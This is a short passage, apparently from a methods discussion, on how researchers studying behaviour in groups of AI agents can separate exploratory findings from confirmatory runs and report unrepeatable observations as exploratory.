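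This reply is more convincing for groups of agents than for human groups, because a second set of runs needs no new participants. The new runs should include new tasks as well as new seeds. But separation does not help when researchers cannot repeat the conditions, for example because the developer has withdrawn the model or the behaviour took weeks to develop on the open internet. In that case, they can publish the observation as exploratory and say how many other patterns they looked for, without stating a rate.
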